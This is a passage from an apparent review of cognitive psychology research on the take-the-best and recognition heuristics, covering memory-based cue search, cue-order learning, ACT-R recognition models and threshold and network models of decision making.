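In all five experiments, participants had learned the facts in order of validity. Someone who always learned the dog first and the jacket second might later recall them in that order out of habit. Bröder and Gaissmaier tested this in a new experiment with 82 people. Half learned the facts in order of validity, and the other half learned them in a different order, with the most valid fact third.

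Take-the-best fitted 21 of the 41 people in the first group but only 11 of the 41 in the second. Another five people in the second group used what the researchers call "take-the-first", going through the cues in the order they had learned them and deciding by the first one that distinguished the suspects. Bröder and Gaissmaier report that these people's response times also followed the order of learning, so choices and times both indicated the same strategy, although five people are very few.

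A substantial number of people in both groups seem to have decided by a single cue (51% and 39%, not a reliable difference). The lessons changed the order in which people searched the cues, and search order is part of the take-the-best theory.

Jahn, Renkewitz and Kunze (2007), in *Heuristics in Multi-attribute Decision Making*, had 75 students memorise facts about ten family holidays, learning the facts in random order. The facts were each holiday's main attraction, means of transport, type of accommodation and sports facility. The students then chose which of two holidays a travel agency should offer. Take-the-best fitted the choices of 36% of the students who had learned the facts as words.

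The response times of these nine students didn't rise steadily either. The students took 4.5 seconds when the best cue distinguished the holidays, 7.8 when the second did, 5.6 when the third did and 6.5 when the fourth did. Jahn and colleagues conclude that people classified as users of take-the-best did not search strictly in order of validity or stop exactly where the rule requires. Times from nine people are noisy, and the screen showed the ideal value of every cue throughout, which may have encouraged students to consider all four. But together with the new murder experiment, the result suggests that the original lessons partly caused the high rates of take-the-best.

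### Why would pictures make a difference?

In Bröder and Schiffer's fourth experiment of 2003, and again in 2006, fewer people used take-the-best when they had learned the facts from pictures of each suspect in her clothes, with her dog, than when they had learned them from words. Bröder and Schiffer had predicted this. People have to recall a list of words one item at a time, so stopping early saves effort. But they may store a picture as a whole and retrieve it all at once, which would let them compare the whole suspect with the witnesses' description for little extra effort. In the third experiment, the pictures showed each item separately, as in a list, and did not change how many people used take-the-best.

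If people retrieve pictures all at once, they should decide faster after learning pictures than after learning words, but they didn't. Bröder and Schiffer therefore also considered that people might recall pictures one detail at a time, but more easily than words, because pictures mean more to them. For example, someone may remember a shirt because it didn't suit the suspect. Platzer and Bröder point out that decision times can't show whether people retrieve pictures all at once, because combining more facts takes extra time, which could cancel out any time saved in retrieval.

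The holiday experiment offers some support for the idea that people match whole patterns. Among students who learned each holiday as a single image, take-the-best fitted 24% and tallying 72%. Only one of the 25 students weighted the cues by validity. Comparing a remembered image with an ideal one would produce this result, because an image doesn't show which of its details matter most.

Platzer and Bröder found a simpler explanation for the murder experiments. They measured how much each item of clothing stood out in the original pictures and found that a less valid cue stood out more than the most valid one. People might have used that cue because it came to mind easily, whatever the format.

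Platzer and Bröder tested this with 67 students and new pictures. In a pilot study, coats had the largest effect on how similar two suspects looked, followed by tops, trousers and bags. For some of the students who learned from pictures, the coat was also the most valid cue and the bag the least, while for others the validities were reversed. Two further groups learned the same facts as words.

| How students learned the facts | Take-the-best | Strategies that combine cues |
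|---|---|---|
| Words, coat most valid | 9 of 16 | 6 of 16 |
| Words, bag most valid | 8 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Pictures, coat most valid | 12 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Pictures, bag most valid | 5 of 17 | 9 of 17 |

Of the four groups of students, only the one whose most conspicuous cue was the least valid mostly combined the cues. In that group, users of take-the-best were slower than people who combined the cues, while in the other three they were faster. Platzer and Bröder infer that ignoring a fact that comes to mind on its own takes more effort than using it.

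The groups were small, and the difference in strategies was only just significant (p = .046). Students may also have doubted that more witnesses would notice a bag than a coat, and so given the bag less weight than instructed. Platzer and Bröder acknowledge this, but say they found the same effect in a task about forged paintings, where such doubts make little sense.

### Making a fact easier to recall

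A conspicuous coat may be easier to learn as well as easier to recall. When people try to remember something, they tend to look at the place where they saw it, even if nothing is there any more. Researchers at the University of Mannheim used this habit to separate ease of learning from ease of recall. Students learned facts about the murder suspects as words, with each type of fact in its own place on the screen. While they judged pairs of suspects, one of the four places, now empty, lit up in purple.

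Take-the-best fitted 59% of the students when the purple field marked the place of the most valid cue, and 26% when it marked the place of the least valid cue. The students remembered all four cues equally well in a final test, so the field must have affected recall or attention during the judgements. The share of students who combined cues rose from 24% to 35%, which accounts for only part of the drop in take-the-best. Many of the other students who gave up take-the-best fitted none of the strategies.

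In a second experiment, the purple field changed position from pair to pair. On pairs where the strategies disagreed, students made the choice predicted by take-the-best 54% of the time when the field marked the best cue and 46% when it marked the worst. The effect is small, but it counts against the idea that a person selects a strategy and keeps to it, because moving an irrelevant patch of colour changed students' choices.

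No one in the picture experiment or the first experiment with the purple field decided solely by the cue that came to mind most easily. An accessible but poor cue still seems to have had some influence on people's decisions.

### Do the ignored facts stay out of mind?

Khader, Pachur and colleagues, in *Memory-based Decision-making with Heuristics*, looked for signs of the search in brain activity. They used pictures to teach students four facts about each of 16 invented companies: its location, its manager's face, its product and the product's colour. Different parts of the back of the brain respond to faces, places and objects, so a brain scan can give some indication of which kind of fact a person is recalling. The researchers then trained the students in take-the-best and told them to use it for every pair of companies. They analysed data from 17 students in one experiment and 15 in another,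 where buildings replaced colours and the cues had a different order of importance.

Response times rose with the number of facts the rule required, and so did activity in the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area involved in controlling memory. The areas for particular kinds of fact were less selective. In the first experiment, where the face was the second most important cue, the face area was already somewhat active when the location alone was enough to decide. Its activity rose strongly when students needed the face as well, but only a little more when they needed further facts. The area for buildings, the second cue in the other experiment, showed a similar pattern, though the difference between the two increases was weaker (p = .078).

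Khader and colleagues conclude that people control which facts they retrieve. They are cautious about interpreting the activity in brain areas associated with facts that weren't needed. This activity might mean that all the facts about a company come to mind automatically, but the face area also responds a little to other kinds of picture.

A later behavioural experiment gives a clearer answer. *Automatic activation of attribute knowledge in heuristic inference from memory* (2013) used the "fan effect", which is that people retrieve any one fact about a thing more slowly when they have learned more facts about it. Dimov, Khader and colleagues (2019), in *How to Model the Neurocognitive Dynamics of Decision Making*, include this effect in a computer model of take-the-best. The strength of the link between an object and each of its facts is

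S − ln(fan)

where S is the maximum strength and fan is the number of facts linked to the object. Retrieval time falls exponentially as a fact becomes more active. If the link counts with its full weight, a person therefore needs three times as long to retrieve a fact about a company with three known facts as about a company with one.

Participants in the 2013 experiment were again told to use take-the-best. Their response times and their accuracy in applying the rule depended on how many facts they had learned about an object, as well as on how many the rule required. If the extra facts had stayed out of mind, they should have made no difference. Khader, Pachur and colleagues then found traces in the brain of both automatic activation of everything linked to an object and controlled retrieval of one fact after another (*Neural signatures of controlled and automatic retrieval processes in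 memory-based decision-making*).

The strict claim that other cues are not activated therefore looks false, even for people who are trying to follow the rule. A weaker version remains possible, in which the other cues become active but people don't use them to decide. These experiments show that people can carry out take-the-best from memory, though with some interference. They don't measure how often people would follow it without instructions.

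### Watching where people look

Researchers can also use the habit of looking at empty places to observe a search in memory. If someone learned about the dog at the top of the screen and the jacket at the bottom, where they look during a decision can indicate which fact they are trying to recall. Frank Renkewitz and Georg Jahn showed in 2012 that this method works in a decision task.

In *Flexible decisions arise from resource-rational memory sampling*, Nicholas, Chen and Mattar (2026) recorded people's gaze as they made decisions in front of a blank screen. People looked towards the places where they had experienced things relevant to the decision, and where they looked influenced what they chose. A neural network trained on the task reproduced both the gaze and the choices by learning to weigh the effort of retrieving a memory against the expected benefit. This fits the idea that people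 limit their search because recall takes effort. It doesn't specifically support take-the-best, since a person could weigh effort against benefit without stopping at the first cue that differs between the options.

### Remembered cases instead of rules

People may also judge without going through cues. According to exemplar models, people judge a new object by its similarity to cases they remember. Someone estimating the size of an unfamiliar town might think of similar towns and base the estimate on their sizes. Rosner et al. (2024), in *Eye movements as a tool to investigate exemplar retrieval in judgments*, point out that exemplar models and rules often predict similar judgments, so researchers need carefully constructed tasks to tell them apart.

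Gaze can also help show how people decide from memory. In *Eye movements reveal memory processes during similarity- and rule-based decision making* (2015), participants memorised information about several job candidates and then judged new ones. People who judged by similarity looked longer at the places where candidates resembling the new one had appeared. People who used a rule did not, which suggests that they weren't recalling earlier candidates.

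How people learn the cues can determine which method they use. Bröder, Newell and Platzer (2010), in *Cue integration vs. exemplar-based reasoning in multi-attribute decisions from memory*, found that changing how the cues were represented could shift people dramatically from using rules to using exemplars, even though the tasks were formally identical.

Participants in the murder experiments can hardly rely on exemplars, because they never find out whether any suspect is guilty and so have no solved cases to compare a suspect with. People who judge real cities usually know roughly how large some of them are, and can compare other cities with those. The share of people who use take-the-best in the murder experiments may therefore overstate the share who use it for cities.

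### Would people search the same way through what they already know?

The murder case is artificial in other ways. Participants know all four facts about every suspect, whereas most people know several things about Milan and perhaps nothing about Modena except its name. The witnesses also supply a ranking of the cues, which people judging cities would have to work out for themselves.

Khader and Jost, in *Take the best in a natural decision setting*, note that nearly all experiments on take-the-best have required participants to learn invented material. They used knowledge people already had instead. After a short session to refresh that knowledge, participants imagined that they had won a flight and chose between real destinations by attributes such as distance from home. In a series of experiments, people using take-the-best again decided faster when they had to compare fewer attributes.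 They were also slower when they knew more about the destinations than the rule required.

The stepwise response times are therefore not just a result of memorising invented facts for hours. However, choosing a holiday is a matter of preference, and the refresher session still brought the chosen attributes to mind beforehand. The result shows how people carry out take-the-best with familiar knowledge, but not how many would use it without such preparation.

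## Could memory and learning supply what the heuristics need?

People who judge real cities have no witnesses to give them the cue order that take-the-best requires, as participants in the murder experiments did. Dougherty, Franco-Watkins and Thomas (2008), in *Psychological Plausibility of the Theory of Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that memory can't supply this order and that the recognition heuristic also rests on a mistaken view of memory. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Goldstein (2008) replied in the same journal issue with *Fast and frugal heuristics are plausible models of cognition*, and both sides added postscripts.

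Most of this exchange is about whether a mind could follow the rules. Showing that it could would remove an objection to the heuristics, but it would not show that people follow them.

### How much work is an exact order?

The critics first questioned whether people could do the counting that take-the-best requires. *2008 Psych Review* (2009), a summary of the exchange, explains that someone who searches by validity must already have worked out the validities and stored them. In 1991, Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting had suggested that people might track frequencies in memory, an idea they took from the psychologists Hasher and Zacks. The critics cited several studies that contradict this idea and added that even someone with perfect counts would face an enormous calculation.

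Juslin and Persson had put a number on it in 2002. Todd and Dieckmann (2004), in *Heuristics for Ordering Cue Search in Decision Making*, show how the number arises. A person has to check each of C cues on every pair that N objects can form. For nine cues and 83 German cities, that makes:

C × N(N − 1)/2 = 9 × (83 × 82)/2 = 30,627 comparisons

At one comparison a second, this would take eight and a half hours. The person would also have to know which city is larger in every pair, and someone who knew that would not need cues to compare these cities.

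Juslin and Persson's count depends on going through the cities pair by pair. Someone with a list of the cities in order of size could instead go down it once for each cue, keeping running totals, and get exactly the same validities in 9 × 83 = 747 steps. That is about a fortieth of the work, though few people could do even this in their heads.

Gigerenzer and colleagues reply that only a few heuristics need an order of cues, and that people can get this order from evolution, from other people or from their own experience, none of which requires an automatic counter. Evolution can hardly have taught people whether a football team or an airport is the better cue to a city's size, but they may well learn this from one another. A hint about the order helped participants a good deal in Newell and Shanks's share market experiment, although few people receive such a clear hint about city sizes.

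Gigerenzer and colleagues also said that they had never been strongly committed to counting, and that people search cues by subjective validity, meaning how valid they believe each cue to be. The critics answered in their postscript that this makes take-the-best vague, a complaint Gigerenzer had made in 1996 about Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's heuristics. In the last reply, *2008 Psych Review* argues that subjective validities are not arbitrary, because people construct them from samples of what they remember.

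The critics have a point, because almost any search order could pass for take-the-best if nobody can say beforehand how a person ranks the cues. Appealing to sampling from memory helps only if researchers specify which cases people sample and how many. Otherwise, they have to ask people for their ranking and check whether people search in that order.

### What about facts that nobody stores?

The second argument is that people lack the data. To work out the validity of the football cue, a person needs pairs in which one city has a team and the other has none, so they must also notice which cities have no team. But people are more sensitive to what they encounter than to what is missing. Someone may read about Cologne's team every week and never read that Bonn has no team in the top league.

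Gigerenzer and colleagues call this argument misinformed. They argue that if memory's failure to record absences made validities impossible to compute, every other measure of how often two things occur together would be impossible to compute too, and most theories of cue learning would be wrong. To learn that dark clouds predict rain, for example, a person needs some idea of how often it rains without them. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can compute validities, but it doesn't rule out the possibility that people give absences too little weight and get the validities wrong.

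The 1996 version of take-the-best treats an unknown feature as absent. If people estimated validities the same way, they could get round the problem, because they would need to store only the teams they have heard of. Their estimates would probably be too high, since people know less about small cities. A small city with a team they have never heard of would count as a city without one, which would make the cue look more valid than it is.

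### Adjusting the order after each judgement

A person could also start with any order of cues and improve it with practice. Todd and Dieckmann adapted several rules that computer scientists devised to keep frequently needed records near the front of a list. After each judgement, the person learns whether they were right and uses that feedback to adjust the order.

In the "tally swap" rule, each cue gains a point when it leads to a right judgement and loses one when it leads to a wrong judgement. Suppose someone's current order, with the tallies so far, is:

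1. Exposition site: 4
2. State capital: 2
3. Football team: 2
4. University: 0

The person compares two cities that don't differ on the first two cues. Only one has a football team, so they choose that city and learn that they were right. The tally for football teams rises to 3, which is at least as high as the tally for state capitals, so the two cues change places. If the judgement had been wrong, the tally would have fallen to 1, which is still above the 0 for universities, and the order would have stayed the same. The person updates the order by comparing two small numbers, without calculating any validities.

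Todd and Dieckmann tested such rules on the 83 German cities, with simulated people who knew every cue value. Each simulated person started with a random cue order and made 100 judgements. The researchers then tested the resulting order on all pairs of cities. They repeated this 10,000 times for each rule.

| How the person orders the cues | Right answers | Cues looked up per pair |
|---|---|---|
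| Random order | 70.0% | 3.34 |
| Move the cue that decided to the front | 69.9% | 2.83 |
| Move it up one place if right, down one if wrong | 71.4% | 3.13 |
| Tally swap | 71.9% | 3.04 |
| Sort all cues by tally | 72.1% | 3.01 |
| Sort all cues by validity so far | 72.4% | 3.21 |
| True validity order | 74.2% | 4.23 |

Simple bookkeeping recovers about half of the advantage that the true validity order of the cues has over a random order. The worst of the 362,880 possible orders is right 62% of the time and the best 75.8%, so a person can't lose or gain much accuracy through the choice of order. About 2% of the orders (7,421) are more accurate than the true validity order.

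But the simulated people hardly learned the validity order. Even when they sorted the cues by their validity so far, their orders after 100 judgements had an average correlation of only .12 with the true one. With the other rules, the correlation was zero or negative. The stopping rule causes this, because someone who stops at the first cue that discriminates learns nothing about the cues further down. The national capital cue, which is perfect but seldom separates two cities, would decide about two of 100 judgements if the person always checked it first, and fewer if they checked it later. Learning worked better in a second data set, on how long mammals live, where the more valid cues also tended to separate more pairs. There, sorting by validity so far was right 77.3% of the time, close to the 78.2% for the true order.

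These simulations therefore address the complaint about hidden work by changing the rule. A mind could easily learn to judge by one good cue at a time, but if it learned about German cities this way, it would rarely search cues in the order take-the-best prescribes. Todd and Dieckmann say that in their own experiments, tally swap best described how people ordered cues.

### Learning from a handful of cases

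Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010), in *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, tried another shortcut, estimating the cue order from a few familiar objects. Seven cities form only 21 pairs, so nine cues would require 189 comparisons instead of 30,627. In 19 real data sets, the researchers estimated the order from two to ten objects and applied it to the rest.

Take-the-best was right 74% of the time after learning from seven objects, and 76% after learning from half of all the objects in a data set. Multiple regression did poorly with samples as small as seven objects, because it needs reliable estimates of every weight. These figures are for a version of take-the-best that uses exact values, such as a city's unemployment rate, whereas most experiments with people have used yes-or-no cues. Two cities almost never have exactly the same unemployment rate, so with exact values the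 first cue nearly always determines the choice and the order of the others hardly matters.

The small samples often gave the wrong cue order. The cue ranked first was actually the most valid in 30% of the samples of four objects and 56% of the samples of ten. Katsikopoulos and colleagues found that accuracy depended much more on getting each cue's direction right (whether a feature goes with higher or lower values) than on getting the order right. Samples of two objects gave the right direction about 60% of the time, and samples of ten about 80%.

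People may know the directions of many cues without having counted anything. Katsikopoulos and colleagues asked 50 students in Berlin about 51 cues from ten of the data sets, for instance whether cities with higher unemployment have more or less homelessness. The students gave the right direction in 67% of cases. The researchers then calculated how accurate take-the-best would be with each student's own directions and ranking, and how accurate tallying would be with the same directions.

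| Data sets and source of the cue knowledge | Take-the-best | Tallying |
|---|---|---|
| Seven intuitive data sets, students' beliefs | 65% | 64% |
| Seven intuitive data sets, half of the real data | 68% | 66% |
| Three counterintuitive data sets, students' beliefs | 42% | 46% |
| Three counterintuitive data sets, half of the real data | 68% | 69% |

Ordinary beliefs were almost as useful as a large sample on the intuitive subjects, but worse than guessing on the other three. For example, students expected roads with lower speed limits to have fewer accidents, but in these data they had more. The researchers sorted the subjects into intuitive and counterintuitive after seeing the students' answers, so the 65% somewhat overstates how useful the beliefs were. Across all ten data sets, the students' beliefs gave 58% accuracy with take-the-best and 59% with tallying.

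These results weaken the claim that people lack the knowledge to use take-the-best. But they give no reason to expect that people do use it, because the same knowledge works equally well for tallying, which doesn't require ordering the cues. Also, the students only answered questions about cues, while the researchers' computer made all the judgements.

### Do people learn how valid cues are?

Rakow, Hinvest and colleagues (2004) looked for this learning directly in two experiments, reported in *Simple heuristics from the Adaptive Toolbox*. Participants made choices about real subjects and rated the cues on validity, on the share of pairs each cue distinguishes, and on success, which combines the two. The ratings showed some learning when the cues differed widely on the quality being rated. But participants partly confused validity with the share of pairs distinguished, so their rankings of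 the cues on these two qualities were more alike than the true rankings. The researchers suggest that when people judge either quality, their judgements move towards the cue's overall success.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Models for How People Learn Cue Search Orders* (Mistry, Lee and Newell, 2016) examined the order in which people look up cues. It reanalysed data from 24 people who had judged 100 pairs of Italian cities and 100 pairs of American ones. The participants didn't see the cities' names, but they could look up as many cues as they liked in any order, and they received feedback after every pair.

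Mistry and colleagues compared 16 models, which combined eight measures of a cue's usefulness with two ways of learning. In the standard way, a person's estimate of validity depends only on pairs for which they looked the cue up and it discriminated. The average estimate is:

(R + 1) / (R + W + 2)

where R and W are the right and wrong judgements the cue has pointed to. The added numbers prevent one lucky success from giving a cue a validity of 1. In the biased way, the person treats every judgement for which they didn't look the cue up as a failure of that cue, and does the same when the cue didn't discriminate. The average estimate then becomes:

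(R + 1) / (T + 2)

where T is the total number of judgements so far.

Suppose that after a person has made 30 judgements, cue A has been right on 8 of the 10 pairs it distinguished, and cue B on 16 of 25. The standard estimates are 9/12 = .75 for A and 17/27 = .63 for B, so the person should search A first. The biased estimates are 9/32 = .28 for A and 17/32 = .53 for B, which would put B first.

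Biased learning predicted people's search orders better than standard learning. It did best when combined either with validity or with the average of validity and the share of pairs a cue distinguishes, and the data did not show which of these two models was better. This supports take-the-best's search rule less than it appears to. Because T is the same for every cue, ranking cues by biased validity amounts to ranking them by how many right judgements they have produced. A mediocre cue that often discriminates can then rank above an excellent one that seldom does. This is closer to Todd and Dieckmann's tallies than to search by validity.

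It is also uncertain how much of the order these participants learned during the task. The experimenters told a second group how valid each cue was and how often it discriminated, and this group used the individual cues in nearly the same proportions as the first (r = .94). The first group may have learned well, but both groups may also have started with the same ideas about which features large cities have. Mistry and colleagues mention such prior beliefs as a possible reason why people explored so little.

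### Ease of recall as a source of order

All these participants could look the cues up. In their third argument, Dougherty and colleagues suggested that when people have to remember cues, the order in which the cues come to mind may depend on factors such as how recently the person came across each one, without the person calculating validity.

Dimov and Link (2017), in *Do People Order Cues by Retrieval Fluency when Making Probabilistic Inferences?*, tested whether people consider first the cues they recall most easily. While participants learned the facts, they saw some cues more often than others, which made those cues easier to recall whether or not they were the valid ones. Participants then made choices from memory. Dimov and Link compared two evidence accumulation models that differed only in the order of the cues. The model that ordered cues by ease of recall best described most participants,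 and the model that ordered them by subjective validity best described a minority.

The result damages take-the-best more than the critics' arguments about counting do, because it concerns what people did. It also agrees with the murder experiments, where some people searched the cues in the order they had learned them. Dimov and Link conclude that ease of recall is the main influence on search order, whatever the validities. That is slightly stronger than one experiment with two models can support. Neither model requires a person to stop at the first cue that discriminates, so the comparison does not test take-the-best's stopping rule.

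Ease of recall might still give people a good enough order in which to consider cues in daily life. If newspapers and conversation often mention features associated with large cities, the facts that come to mind first will tend to be useful. Someone who relied on ease of recall would judge by one good reason without knowing or considering how valid it was.

### Can a theory of memory produce recognition?

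The critics also objected that the recognition heuristic treats recognition as all or nothing, although models of memory treat it as a matter of degree, and that familiarity could explain Goldstein and Gigerenzer's results. Gigerenzer and colleagues answered that the heuristic starts from a person's judgement of whether they recognise a name, which is yes or no even if the strength of the underlying memory varies. The critics replied that a theory is vague if it doesn't explain how memory produces this judgement. Gigerenzer and colleagues pointed out that Lael Schooler and Ralph Hertwig had explained it in 2005 using ACT-R, a general computer model of the mind that researchers also apply to learning and problem solving.

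Gaissmaier, Schooler and Mata (2008), in *An ecological perspective to cognitive limits*, describe the model step by step. In ACT-R, every memory has an activation, which rises each time a person meets the item and decays afterwards. In its standard form, the activation is:

A = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

where each t is the time since one of the n encounters and d is the rate of decay. The person retrieves the memory with probability:

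1 / (1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s))

where τ is a threshold and s is the amount of random noise. Schooler and Hertwig counted a city as recognised whenever the model retrieved it.

The more often the *Chicago Tribune* mentioned a German city, the more often they presented its name to the model over the simulated days. They then fitted the retrieval equation to the share of University of Chicago students who had recognised each city, and programmed the model to choose the recognised city when it recognised only one, and to guess otherwise. The model's choices closely matched the students'.

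The model also yields a surprising prediction, that forgetting can make judgements more accurate. Imagine that someone read about one city 4, 9 and 16 days ago, and about a smaller one only once, 100 days ago. With a threshold of −1 and noise of .5 (values chosen for illustration), the equations give:

| Decay rate (d) | Recognises the larger city | Recognises the smaller city | Recognises only the larger |
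|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 88% | 12% |
| .5 | 90% | 7% | 83% |
| 1 | 57% | under 1% | 57% |

People can use the recognition heuristic only when they recognise just one of two names. If they forgot nothing, they would usually recognise both, and if they forgot rapidly, they would often recognise neither. In Schooler and Hertwig's simulation, the heuristic was most accurate at intermediate rates of memory decay.

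Schooler and Hertwig's model answers the complaint that the recognition heuristic has no theory of memory behind it. It shows that mechanisms devised for other purposes can turn newspaper mentions into a yes-or-no signal that correlates with city size. It is much weaker evidence that people judge by that signal alone, because Schooler and Hertwig built the heuristic into the model. They had also fitted the model's recognition rates to those of the students, who usually chose the recognised city, so the model's choices were likely to match theirs closely. A model that weighed recognition together with other knowledge might have matched the students' choices too.

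Activation in the model varies by degrees, but recognition is yes or no because ACT-R doesn't allow a decision rule to read activation directly. A rule can register only whether retrieval succeeds and how long it takes. Schooler and Hertwig used retrieval time for a second rule, the fluency heuristic, in which a person who recognises both cities chooses the one whose name they recognise faster. They assumed that people notice differences of more than 100 milliseconds. If people can do that, they have some access to how strong a memory is, and the recognition heuristic needs the extra assumption that they disregard it whenever they recognise only one name. The evidence that people follow recognition less often when they seem unsure of it counts against this assumption.

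By 2011 the two camps had moved closer together. Michael Dougherty wrote *Four challenges for cognitive research on the recognition heuristic* with Tomlinson and Julian Marewski, who had worked with Gigerenzer on the heuristic (Tomlinson, Marewski and Dougherty, 2011). They call it perfectly appropriate to start from memory's output, but argue that researchers should now study such judgements within well-specified models of memory. Those models would also have to cover memory's failures, including false memories. Tomlinson and colleagues also knew of only one detailed quantitative model of how a person comes to rely on recognition instead of something else, so even a complete account of why someone recognises Milan would not have explained why they based their judgement on recognising it.

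## Is take-the-best a separate strategy or one setting of a single mechanism?

In the share-market experiments, some participants stopped at the first cue that distinguished two companies, while others bought nearly every cue. Proponents of the adaptive toolbox explain this by saying that people have several strategies and choose different ones. Other psychologists think everyone judges by the same process, but some quantity in it is higher for some people than for others. If they are right, take-the-best describes how people behave when that quantity is at one end of its range, and isn't a separate strategy.

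Researchers have worked out three such accounts mathematically. They differ in what varies: how much evidence a person wants before deciding, how much more good cues count than poor ones, or how far experience can change a person's prior expectations.

### A threshold for enough evidence

In 2005, Ben Newell suggested replacing the toolbox with an adjustable spanner. The width of its jaws stands for the amount of evidence a person collects before choosing. Lee and Cummins (2004), in *Evidence accumulation in decision making*, had already turned this idea into a model. A person looks up cues from the most to the least valid, as in take-the-best, but keeps a running total. A cue with validity v adds or subtracts its log-odds:

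ln(v / (1 − v))

The person stops when the total in favour of either object reaches a threshold. If the cues run out first, they choose whichever object is ahead. (Adding log-odds is strictly correct only if the cues are independent of one another, so even a person who uses every cue this way ignores overlaps between them.)

In *Adjusting the Spanner*, Newell, Collins and Lee (2007) used six cues with validities from .97 down to .55. In one test pair, object A has the profile 100011 and object B has 011100.

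| Cue | Validity | Log-odds | Favours | Running total for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .97 | 3.48 | A | 3.48 |
| 2 | .90 | 2.20 | B | 1.28 |
| 3 | .82 | 1.52 | B | −0.24 |
| 4 | .64 | 0.58 | B | −0.81 |
| 5 | .56 | 0.24 | A | −0.57 |
| 6 | .55 | 0.20 | A | −0.37 |

Someone with a threshold of 3 chooses A after one cue, as take-the-best predicts, while someone with a threshold of 4 looks at all six cues without reaching that threshold and chooses B. Newell and colleagues call the second behaviour "rational", and it amounts to a weighted-additive strategy with log-odds as the weights.

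A threshold in between produces behaviour that matches neither strategy. With a threshold of 2, a person stops at once if the first or second cue distinguishes the objects, because each is worth more than 2. But if the first difference comes at the third cue, worth 1.52, they look further. If the fourth cue favours the same object, the total reaches 2.09 and they stop.

This could explain why so many people in the share-market experiments bought cues they didn't need. A threshold is a desired level of confidence, and a log-odds total of 2 corresponds to being 88% sure. The best cue in Newell and Shanks's first experiment had a validity of .80, so a person who wanted to be 88% sure had to buy more cues. Hausmann and Läge (2008), in *Sequential evidence accumulation in decision making*, argue that differences in the confidence people want can explain how much information they acquire.

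### Which evidence supports the threshold?

Lee and Cummins trained participants with feedback, then gave them pairs on which take-the-best and the rational model disagree. The threshold model accounted for 84.5% of participants' decisions, more than either model alone. It also did best on minimum description length, which rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for being able to fit many other data sets.

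Newell and colleagues repeated the test with 47 students, who had to work out which of two women was more likely to belong to a secret society. The cues were six items of clothing, each in one of two colours. Some students trained on written descriptions and others on drawings. The two strategies agreed on all 119 training pairs, so the feedback favoured neither. Each student then judged five critical pairs without feedback, four times as text and four times as drawings.

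Across the group, 53% of choices followed take-the-best, but most individuals were much more consistent. Twelve students followed take-the-best on at least 80% of their choices and eight followed the rational model. Nine followed one strategy for text and the other for drawings, and 18 were inconsistent. Unlike in the murder experiments, drawings didn't generally lead people to combine cues. Of the nine who switched, five did so in the expected direction and four in the opposite one, perhaps because the students could see the clothes and didn't have to recall them.

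| Model | Choices explained | Description length |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses take-the-best | 53% | 191 |
| Everyone uses the rational model | 46% | 207 |
| Two groups with stable thresholds | 70% | 155 |
| Thresholds can change between text and drawings | 87% | 91 |

The last model is clearly the best of the four. Sorting students after the fact does not fully explain the 87%, because if everyone had guessed, labelling each block of 20 choices by its more common answer would have matched only about 59% of the choices.

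But none of the four models is a toolbox. Take-the-best and the rational model each assume that everybody uses the same strategy, which proponents of the toolbox deny. The best cue distinguished the two women in every critical pair, so any threshold below 3.48 predicts the same choices as take-the-best, and any higher threshold predicts the same choices as the rational model. A toolbox containing those two strategies, with each student choosing one for text and one for drawings, would explain the same 87%. The experiment shows stable differences between people, but not whether they come from different thresholds or different strategies.

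Newell and colleagues prefer the threshold model partly because it avoids the question of how people select a tool. But it raises the similar question of what sets the threshold. They say an important next step is to find out how costs, consequences and the supply of information affect it. The model also doesn't explain why four students wanted more evidence when they read text and five wanted more when they looked at drawings.

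### A network that weighs everything at once

A parallel constraint satisfaction model has no threshold for search, because all the available cues influence the judgement from the start. Andreas Glöckner and Tilmann Betsch applied this kind of network to decisions in 2008, and Glöckner, Benjamin Hilbig and Marc Jekel fully specified a version in 2014.

There is a node for each cue, a node for each option, and a source node whose activation is always 1. The links between them have these weights:

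- **Source to cue:** (v − .5)ᴾ, where v is the cue's validity and P is the person's sensitivity to differences in validity.
- **Cue to option:** .01 if the cue speaks for the option and −.01 if it speaks against it.
- **Option to option:** −.20, so that each option suppresses the other.

All the cue and option nodes start at zero and then change in small steps. At each step, a node's input is the sum of the activations of the nodes linked to it, each multiplied by the weight of the link. If a is the node's current activation and the input is positive, its new activation is:

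.95a + input × (1 − a)

The .95 means that activation decays by 5% per step, and the last factor keeps it from exceeding 1. (With negative input, the factor is 1 + a, which keeps it above −1.) For example, if a cue has a validity of .9 and P is 1, its link to the source is .4. If we ignore the weak influence of the options, the cue's activation rises from 0 to .40, .62 and .74 in the first three steps and levels off at .89. Meanwhile the options compete. When one gains a small lead, it suppresses its rival, and the lead grows until the network stops changing. The person chooses the option with the higher activation.

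The number of steps the network needs predicts how long a person takes to decide, and the final gap between the options predicts how confident they feel. The network needs more steps and ends with a smaller gap when a good cue favors one option and several weaker cues favor the other than when all the cues agree. If a person uses take-the-best and the best cue distinguishes the options, the weaker cues should not affect their decision time or confidence.

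Because the links run in both directions, the leading option also strengthens the cues that support it. People should therefore come to think better of the cues that favour the option they are about to choose. In take-the-best, by contrast, cue validities are fixed before the search begins.

The sensitivity P does much the same job as the threshold in the spanner model. With cue validities of .9, .8, .7 and .6, the links from the source are:

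| Sensitivity | First cue | Second cue | Third cue | Fourth cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P = 1 | .4 | .3 | .2 | .1 |
| P = 3 | .064 | .027 | .008 | .001 |

At P = 1, the network chooses 0110 over 1000, as the weighted-additive strategy does. At P = 3, the first link is larger than the other three combined, so the network chooses 1000 even over 0111. A person with this setting would appear from their choices to be using take-the-best, although the network uses all four cues.

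Glöckner, Hilbig and Jekel tested their network model against a set of separate strategies by changing the environment, so that relying on the best cue sometimes worked better than combining cues, and sometimes worse. People's choices shifted as both accounts predict. The researchers then compared response times, confidence ratings and eye movements, and checked how well each account predicted choices in one environment from behaviour in another. All of these comparisons favoured the network model.

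This is more informative than the choices in the secret-society experiment, because the strategies and the network make different predictions about time and confidence. It also agrees with Glöckner and Bröder's earlier result that networks of this kind described most of their participants best. But all the information was on display in both cases, which makes it easy to take in several cues at once. The network is also of little use for explaining how people search when they have to pay for cues or recall them one by one, where the threshold model is more natural.

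### Separating one reason from many by response time

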